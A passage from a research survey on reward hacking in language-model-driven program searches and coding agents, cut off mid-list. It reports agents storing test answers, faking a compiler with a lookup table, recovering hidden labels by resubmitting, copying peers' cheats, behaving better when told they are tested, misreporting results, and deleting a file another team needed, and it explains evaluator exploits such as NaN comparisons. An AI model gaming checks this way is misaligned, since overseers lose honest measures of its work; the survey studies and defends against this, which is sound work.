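The evaluator is safer if it accepts only plain data. The candidate can run in a separate process and write its points to a file as numbers, which the evaluator then reads into its own list. None of the candidate's code comes with the numbers, so it can't change how the evaluator measures the list's length.

AlphaEvolve's developers also saw programs get high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. The special value "not a number", which computers use for undefined results such as 0/0, can cause similar trouble. Any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another number comes out false, so an evaluator that rejects candidates whose constraint violation is above 0 will accept one whose violation is "not a number". Accepting only candidates whose violation is at most 0 avoids this and gives the same results for ordinary numbers.

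*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. It draws on more than 2,300 experiments by 11 mathematicians but gives no rate. Before each search, a "critique agent" checked the set-up against a list of known tricks. It caught common tricks, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users typically ran a short search, looked at what it exploited, and started again with a corrected evaluator.

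### Shortcuts in machine-learning experiments

Many parts of a machine-learning experiment can fail, and the evaluator still has to assign a score when they do. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used it to improve a prompt that disguises harmful requests, so they could test the probes against harder cases.

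In early runs of this second search, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the disguised requests so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted the resulting lack of a response as a success. Kramár and colleagues changed the metric to count it as a failure, which mitigated the problem.

The probe search had a different weakness, random error. A probe's accuracy depends partly on its random starting values, and Kramár and colleagues believe that much of an early improvement came from lucky values. They reduced the noise by training each design several times. The search evaluated about 2,500 designs and found better probes. The weighted error on test data fell from 3.5% for the starting design to 2.5%, a smaller improvement than one would expect from the search's own score.

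In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design statistical models that other AI systems can understand. Each statistical model prints a description of itself, such as a formula. A language model reads only this description and answers questions about the statistical model's behaviour, such as what it predicts when the first input is 2 and the others are 0. The interpretability score is the share of 43 such tests passed. The agents tried to raise both this score and predictive accuracy.

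The agents could see the tests. Their instructions prohibited writing down the answers without building a model, but some of the resulting descriptions contained the answers anyway. Singh and colleagues exposed this with 157 new tests, on which the models with those descriptions scored much lower. They suggest hiding the questions and expected answers behind a service that returns only results.

Singh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.65 between the old and new scores of the remaining models. This is weak evidence that those models are sound, because the researchers had first removed the ones whose scores dropped most on the new tests, which raises the correlation. Better evidence comes from a separate benchmark, where ten selected models improved the work of four data-analysis agents by 8% to 73%, although a language model did the grading.

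The language model that answered the questions also introduced errors. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, the score of one standard method fell from 0.53 to 0.15. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when a description lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

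### Why language models find these faults

Random mutation can find some faults easily. The genetic algorithm that produced worthless quantum codes used no language model, and deleting the five characters `[-k:]` is a small enough change to happen by accident. Other exploits need many correct changes at once. A list with a false length takes about 50 characters of code, and most incomplete versions either crash or have no effect on the score. Choosing all 50 characters at random from the 95 on a keyboard would produce the right code with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁹. A language model can write all of it in one edit because it has seen thousands of similar definitions.

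A language model can also use what it reads. Georgiev and colleagues stress that its edits follow the logic of the parent program and the user's advice, rather than changing characters at random. If the tests are visible, it can copy their expected answers, as some of Singh and colleagues' agents did. A conventional genetic algorithm that rearranges a fixed set of arithmetic operations can't read a test file or define a new type of list. Restricting the language candidates are written in removes many exploits, but it also rules out any good solutions that need the missing features.

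None of these projects compared the two kinds of mutation on the same faulty evaluator, so there is no measure of how much more often language models find faults. Language models also vary in how readily they exploit a fault. Poudel and colleagues expect models that reason before answering to follow an unenforced rule more often, but they didn't test this. Singh and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since the recited answers were most prominent in a run with the coding agent Codex at its highest reasoning setting.

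### How an exploit takes over a population

In an evolving population, an exploit has to arise only once. Suppose each new program descends from the better of two programs picked at random from the previous generation. Suppose also that the exploit beats every honest program and that children always inherit it. A child then has an honest parent only if both picks are honest. If a fraction p of the population has the exploit, the fraction in the next generation is on average

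1 − (1 − p)²,

which is almost 2p when p is small. A population of 1,000 programs with one exploit would change roughly as follows.

| Generation | Share with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 98% |

An exploit that starts as a single copy has about a one-in-five chance of disappearing by bad luck. OpenEvolve's archive removes that chance, because only a higher-scoring program can displace the exploit from its cell, and Poudel and colleagues' honest policies had almost no room to score above 95.6. The separate populations also exchange programs at intervals, which can spread an exploit between them.

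In language-model searches, tricks that exploit the evaluator can also spread through the prompt. The prompt in Poudel and colleagues' system contains the parent and three to five other programs from the archive, so the model can copy a trick from one of these into the child of a parent that doesn't use it. After repairing an evaluator, a designer should therefore rescore the whole archive, because old programs with inflated scores would otherwise still be used as parents and examples.

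### Imitation among agents

AI agents that share their work, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did, can copy exploits directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most of them ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it did either of these forbidden things to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code submissions, usually labelled "accepted"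 if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they didn't.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 single agents given this sentence and in 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it.

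Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid warns against a general ranking of models, citing another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

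An accepted cheat might act as permission or show other agents how to pass, and the experiments support both explanations. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even without an example to copy, which fits the permission explanation. When a line added to the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still used the method, which fits the demonstration explanation. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one cheated.

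Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record was empty.

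Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through a network comes from a single programming problem. Comparing agents with and without a cheating neighbour also gives weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid didn't assign most of the cheating neighbours at random.

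Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% cheated if it labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, which had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

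These rates probably overstate how often agents would copy an exploit in an ordinary search, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and no honest program could pass every test. An ordinary search usually offers some honest way to raise the score. The results do show that imitation differs from parent selection. In an evolutionary search, an exploit stops producing descendants once the evaluator rejects it and it leaves the archive, but agents may still copy a rejected exploit if they can read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the exploit from the shared record would stop them.

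## How the score and the goal separate over a long search

Researchers can tell whether a search is still making real progress by also scoring its candidates with a held-out check, whose results the search never receives. The gap between the two scores can grow even while the candidates improve. Suppose a program passes 50% of the tests that guide the search and 45% of the held-out ones. If more searching raises these figures to 90% and 70%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 20, but the program is much better. If the figures then move to 95% and 60%, the search has started to make the program worse.

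### Gains that don't carry over

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' scores on a public set of evaluations, whose results they could see, with their scores on a more realistic set that the researchers held back. The comparison covers thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent designs. The agents' task is to write faster GPU kernels in KernelBench and to write programs for optimisation problems from programming contests in ALE-Bench.

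In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the public score rose without any gain on the realistic tasks. The rate increased with search length, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking. Besides exploits, though, the count includes programs that merely overfit the public evaluations and programs whose real improvement is too small to show up on the other tasks. It also doesn't distinguish candidates that got worse from those that stayed the same.

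The hack rate may rise between 10 and 100 steps partly because a run can't count as a hack until its public score has improved, and more runs have improved by step 100. For example, if 40% of runs have improved their score by step 10 and 88% by step 100, and 66% of the improvements are false at both points, the rate would climb from 26% to 58%. Longer searches would then produce more false successes even if the agents were no more inclined to hack.

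### Programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). An agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

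The specification requires these combinations to work, and for every task a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents tested came close to passing every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps between visible and hidden scores of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Weaker language models tended to have larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same.

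Three of the programs show how differently a gap can arise.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 |

Both compilers came from the same run of OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex first wrote a real compiler, a 7,900-line program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looks up the stored answer. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Here the gap between the visible and hidden scores did reflect harm, since the visible score rose by 44 points while the hidden score fell from 43% to 0%.

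Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. In the database, for example, the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in that case, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how often agents cheat.

Some gap can appear even without any exploit, because a test that combines features gives a program more chances to fail. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a program passes a test of three features only 86% of the time, a gap of 9 points.

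A gap of zero doesn't prove that a program is sound either, since both sets of tests may miss the same fault. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden tests can't cover every use of a program. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways of detecting reward hacking on programming problems where agents could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

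### Larger programs and longer searches

The worst gaps in SpecBench grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues give this figure as 28 points and don't mention that it describes the worst cases. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

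One likely reason is that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950, so having one test per feature covers a smaller share of what can go wrong as features are added.

The gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe as the search went on. The typical gap grew late in the run for two of the three search methods but stayed fairly flat for the third, which refines a single program and keeps the best version so far. This makes the trend over time less clear than in the KernelBench and ALE-Bench study. No search method was safest for every agent. Codex got its best hidden score from a tree search that explores several branches, but the same method produced the largest gap for the open-source agent OpenCode.

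Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests can show an agent what it has missed, but they don't help much if the agent can't build the missing part.

### Formulas that break physical rules

Chemists use density functional theory to calculate a molecule's energy from the distribution of its electrons. The calculation relies on a formula called the exchange–correlation functional. Nobody knows its exact form, and chemists have proposed more than 200 approximations. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for a better approximation, starting from ωB97M-V, one of the most accurate human designs.

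The search used chemical data in three parts. It fitted each candidate's adjustable numbers to the training data and scored the candidate by its error on the validation data. It never used the test data. The score was

(3.45 ÷ validation error) × 0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of rules the candidate breaks and errors are in kilocalories per mole. Each broken rule therefore costs 10% of the score. Three of the rules come from physics. The fourth requires the calculated energies to stay nearly the same when the computer divides space more finely.

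Duston and colleagues also ran a search without the penalties. Every top-scoring functional from one such run broke at least three of the four rules, and the best one broke them all. One of its faults is easy to follow. Electrons have one of two spins, usually called up and down, and swapping the labels shouldn't change the energy. The winning functional contained a term proportional to

ζ = (ρ↑ − ρ↓)/(ρ↑ + ρ↓),

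where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of the two kinds of electron. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of ζ and so changes the energy. The search kept the term because it reduced the training error for molecules with unequal numbers of up and down electrons, such as oxygen.

The test data didn't reveal this fault. The rule-breaking functional had a test error of 3.49, lower than ωB97M-V's 3.64. Chemists conventionally call the more numerous electrons "up", so the data probably never include the same molecule with its labels swapped. Testing on held-out data of the same kind can miss a fault that an explicit test of the rule would find immediately.

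### Validation improves while the test gets worse

The constrained searches show a different failure, in which the validation error no longer predicts the test error well. The table compares the best functionals from ByteDance's model Seed 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. For the last row, Duston and colleagues used a single population and chose parents mostly from the top scorers. Their normal search used four populations and chose 80% of parents at random.

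| Functional | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| Seed 2.0, no rules | 3.95 | 3.49 |
| Seed 2.0, physical rules | 3.65 | 3.41 |
| Seed 2.0, all four rules | 3.78 | 3.44 |
| GPT 5.4, physical rules | 3.74 | 3.78 |
| GPT 5.4, all four rules | 3.65 | 3.96 |
| Seed 2.0, mostly top-scoring parents | 3.64 | 4.09 |

Three of these functionals have almost the same validation error, between 3.64 and 3.65, but their test errors are 3.41, 3.96 and 4.09. Only the first is better than the human design on the test data. The functional with the lowest validation error of all has the highest test error.

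Its code shows how this happened. The search had copied 61 of the functional's 65 numerical parameters unchanged from the parent and fitted only the other 4. The search fits each such small addition using only the training data, but keeps it if the validation error falls. The optimiser's curse therefore repeats over generations, and after hundreds of rounds many of the surviving additions suit the validation data by chance.

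The effect grew as the search ran longer. When Duston and colleagues extended the search with all four rules from 400 to 800 iterations, the validation error, which the search used as its score, continued to improve slightly while the test error got substantially worse.

The paper's headline result is that its best functional improves on ωB97M-V by 9%. That figure was calculated on the validation and test data combined, leaving out one set of molecules, and the search had already used the validation data to choose the winner. On the test data alone, the improvement is 6%. GPT 5.4's functionals are about 4% better than ωB97M-V on the combined measure but worse on the test data.

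To save time, Duston and colleagues calculated all energies with electron densities from ωB97M-V instead of computing a separate density for each new functional. Both the validation and test errors rely on this shortcut, so neither tests whether the improvement would hold in a full calculation.

### Performance gap recovered

In the Anthropic experiment with nine research agents, the problem was to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

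PGR = (P − P_weak)/(P_strong − P_weak).

P is the strong model's performance after training with the new method, P_weak is the weak model's performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct labels is right 80%, and the strong model trained with the new method is right 75%, then PGR is 0.75.

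The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

Both figures come from the test set, but the agents could submit to it without limit, so Wen and colleagues concede that it was in effect a validation set. The 0.97 shows that the agents were very good at raising this score, but it needs support from data not used in the search.

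Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, probably because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate on coding. This is good evidence that the agents had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset, although two methods are a small sample.

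One of the methods was less successful when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training system on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model than those in the experiment. The best configuration improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. That method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, so this was not a test of the 0.97 result. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract the large model's preferences well enough, and they didn't try several other ways of doing so.

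### Hacks that a distance score didn't prevent

The agents also raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers, kept models with lucky random starting values, and used repeated submissions to recover some of the hidden labels. On coding questions they ran the code to check whether it was correct, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

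PGR is already a normalised distance score, since the share of the gap still to close is 1 − PGR. The target was sensible, and none of these hacks relied on scoring above it. They worked because a leaked label or a shortcut in the data also reduces the measured distance. A distance score can stop a search from overshooting its target, but a candidate that gets closer by illegitimate means scores as well as one that gets equally close legitimately.

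Some of the shortcuts would also have passed an ordinary held-out check. The mathematics and coding datasets each had a second test set of different or harder questions, meant to show whether a method works outside its training data. High-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these questions, because the questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

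### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

A faulty score can also mislead researchers who compare search methods. To justify an evolutionary search, they often compare it with independent sampling, in which a language model writes many programs from the task description alone. Both methods usually generate the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this favours evolution, because its prompts also contain earlier programs and grow during the run. In their data, an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens to produce, while an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000.

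Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and compared them with up to 8,000 independently sampled programs per task. They also reran leading programs to check that each completed the whole task. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling after this audit, with a range covering the three systems.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
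|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Serving language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It kept a clear lead only on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a region so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

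The audit removed programs that exploited the evaluator. This reduced evolution's advantage much more than comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs. Before the audit, the AdaEvolve system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 on transaction scheduling, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted the result. With such programs removed, the ratio was 1.02. Across all 15 comparisons at equal tokens, the audit reduced evolution's average advantage from about 35% to 7%, almost entirely because of this one case. Among the audited results, switching from equal programs to equal tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

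The search found the scheduling exploit early and then built on it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Giving both methods equal budgets couldn't reveal the exploit, because the ratio was 5.06 whether Oved and colleagues counted programs or tokens.

Their audit could have missed another exploit. In the data-transfer task, the evaluator calculated costs from network data that the candidate supplied, so a candidate could deliver all the data, pass the check for complete delivery and still report a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the evaluation gives the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught this exploit only by comparing the candidate's network with the original.

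The results probably understate what evolution can do in a long search. The comparison stopped when the independent programs ran out, and by then Oved and colleagues had used only about a fifth of the logged evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving, while the last doubling of independent programs had added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task. A small ratio can also matter a lot in mathematics, where an improvement of well under 1% can set a new record.

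### Agents that hacked less as they improved

The score and the goal don't always move further apart. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of its own research agent. The agent works on research tasks and can see a public score for each solution. A second agent proposes changes to the first agent's code, and AIDE² keeps a change only if the rewritten agent's solutions do better on private data. In eight days it tried 99 changes and accepted seven.

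Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on KernelBench problems that they had not used to choose the changes. Each agent tried to speed up kernels in isolation. The researchers put these kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. Across 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, the rate of reward hacking fell as the agent improved.

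| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 proposed changes | 39% |
| After 85 proposed changes | 32% |
| Agent developed by people | 39% |

With 38 pairs, the fall from 55% to 32% is about nine fewer cases. That is unlikely to be chance if the pairs are independent, but results for the same kernel in different training programs are probably related. The final agent and the one developed by people differ by only about three cases, which is too small a difference to mean much.

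This check can also count honest work as hacking. If a kernel takes up 5% of a training step, doubling its speed shortens the step by 2.5%, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in running time. The problem affects every agent, so it is more likely to distort the rates than the direction of the change.

Srikanth and colleagues don't identify which changes reduced the hacking. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will determine the score and that general solutions are better. The agent also has a rule meant to avoid candidates with unusually high scores, but when the researchers replayed the runs, the rule had never changed which candidate the agent chose. Selection is a plausible explanation, because an agent that chases false gains in the public score does badly on private data, and AIDE² would therefore tend to reject changes that encourage this.

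If so, the result fits with the other studies. Within each task the agent still followed a public score, but the outer search rewarded it for gains that carried over to the private score. Because the outer search was optimising the private score, it could have overfitted that score too. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the agent developed by people.

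### Do newer models cheat less?

News reports in December 2026 described the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as far less likely to cheat than their rivals. The reports draw on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, adds the figures for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

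| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting an evaluator. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benchmark also tests agents on ordinary tasks, not in searches that run for hundreds of steps, so it can't show whether cheating increases with the length of a search.

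The figures mainly compare developers, and they are weaker evidence that newer models cheat less. Google's Gemini 4 models have much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the rates for Neon and Hydrogen differ by more than a factor of two, although their reports are dated only six days apart. Earlier Claude models did badly on other tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one programming benchmark. The difference between that rate and the 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is not good evidence of progress, because the tasks were different.

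A single model's cheating rate can vary widely between tests. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments with faulty tests, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a third benchmark as still in development. Opus 5.5 cheated on it about 30% of the time, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 10%.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In one scenario that tempts models to cheat, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one scenario. In some other runs, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and when the automated grader correctly flagged this as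 cheating, peralice at first thought it was a false alarm.

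## Checks and limits placed around the score

Designers can rarely make a score match the intended goal exactly, so they add safeguards that limit how far a search can raise the score without getting closer to the goal. Each safeguard prevents only some failures.

### Gates and penalties

Many searches have to respect a constraint, such as a memory limit or a rule that shapes must not overlap. A common method is to subtract a penalty for breaking it:

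objective = score − w × violation.

If a violation of size 1 raises the score by 5 points, the objective changes by 5 − w, where w is the penalty weight, so breaking the rule improves the objective whenever w is below 5. Setting w = 10 makes this violation lower the objective, but one of the same size that gains 50 points would still raise it, and a long search has many chances to find such a violation.

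A candidate that fails a hard gate gets a failing score however fast or efficient it is, so it can't make up for the failure with gains elsewhere. Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve users to keep correctness as a hard gate and calls this "the primary defense" against gaming the metric. For designers who still prefer penalties, its *Reward hacking prevention* recommends raising the penalty weight substantially and, if solutions still break the rule, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever they score.

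The drawback of a gate is that it makes the score flat, so a program that passes four of five tests scores no better than one that passes none. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends giving partial credit for tests passed and treating even hard constraints as soft penalties.

A designer can give the search a way to tell which invalid programs are closer to passing while still ranking them all below valid ones. If every valid program scores at least 0, an invalid one can score minus the share of tests it fails. A program that passes four of five tests then scores −0.2, and one that passes none scores −1. Neither can outrank a valid program by running faster.

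A gate enforces only the requirements it tests. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a language model to write fast GPU kernels that replace code from the PyTorch library. Small models often copied or called the PyTorch code instead. A stronger model wrote its own versions of the simple operations but left the slow operation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator. This stops both tricks, but it also rejects a kernel that speeds up the convolution and leaves something trivial to PyTorch.

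Gates matter most when honest success is rare. Some training methods adjust each answer's reward by subtracting the average for its group and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, that answer's adjusted reward is √7, or about 2.6, however small the original was. If that answer is a hack, the training strongly reinforces it.

Designers also need a rule for failed measurements. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a search that rewrote the instructions of a language model that rates code. One rewrite replaced the rating guide with a placeholder. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the evaluator recorded 3 out of 5 for each one. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original ratings were, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, so the search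 selected the placeholder. Rejecting replies that lacked a rating would have prevented this.

### How many metrics?

AlphaEvolve can use several scores at once. It keeps the best program on each metric, and it keeps any other program unless another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Google Cloud advises using no more than three to five metrics, because with too many, almost every program is unbeaten on something and the search loses direction.

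The effect is easy to calculate for 100 programs whose scores on different metrics are independent.

| Number of metrics | Unbeaten programs out of 100, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten metrics, selection eliminates few programs. Real metrics are rarely independent. Fewer programs remain unbeaten if the metrics tend to rise together, and more do if they conflict.

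Adding the metrics into one number avoids this problem, but the search may then raise whichever metric is easiest to improve and ignore the rest. Google Cloud suggests lowering that metric's weight and expects designers to need two or three trial runs to get the weights right.

Its other suggestions target known tricks. Designers can scan programs for forbidden commands, check that the code outside the editable part is unchanged, and keep the scoring code where the language model can't read it. They can also run each program twice on the same input to reveal hidden randomness, and investigate any program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer.

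Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which stop a program from improving its score by being run again. But fixed seeds give the search the same test points every time. A designer worried about programs that overfit those points needs new ones, at least for the final check.

### Why held-out checks wear out

A held-out check is informative because the search has not optimised the candidates against it. Using its results to guide the search removes this advantage.

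If a test with 100 yes-or-no questions reports the number of correct answers after each submission, an agent that knows none of the answers can score 100% in at most 101 submissions. It first answers yes to everything, then changes one answer at a time and resubmits. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the original was. The agents in the weak-to-strong study recovered some hidden labels through repeated submissions.

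The same leak occurs more slowly when nobody cheats, because the optimiser's curse applies each time a designer uses the test set to choose between candidates. The test set then becomes a validation set, and the designer needs new data for an unbiased result.

Small held-out sets can also barely detect anything. Wahi split a suite of 100 contract-review cases into 81 for the search and 19 held out, and released only the overall pass rate on the 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the search cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, which Wahi presents as evidence of real improvement. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged system could change a result by one. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

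Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test cases that a system can pass only by cheating. The idea came from a mistake in a suite of 47 cases, one of which expected the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Agents that found stored answer files passed all 47, so a perfect score became evidence of cheating. The same system without access to files passed 68.1%. Canaries can expose an agent that copies the expected answers, but not one that scores well by exploiting a fault in the scoring formula.

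### What a sealed audit guarantees

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a limit on how far a held-out score can overstate progress. They consider a learner whose reward at each step is the fall in its error on a fixed audit:

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ).

Here θₜ is the model after step t, and E is its average error over all the cases the audit could draw on. When the rewards are added up, every intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

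r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T).

The total reward therefore equals the real improvement, however long the search lasts. In practice, an audit uses a finite sample of cases, so it measures E with some error. If this error is at most Δ for every model the search could reach, the total reward can exceed the real improvement by at most 2Δ, because only the starting and final measurements remain in the sum.

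The proof depends on three conditions:

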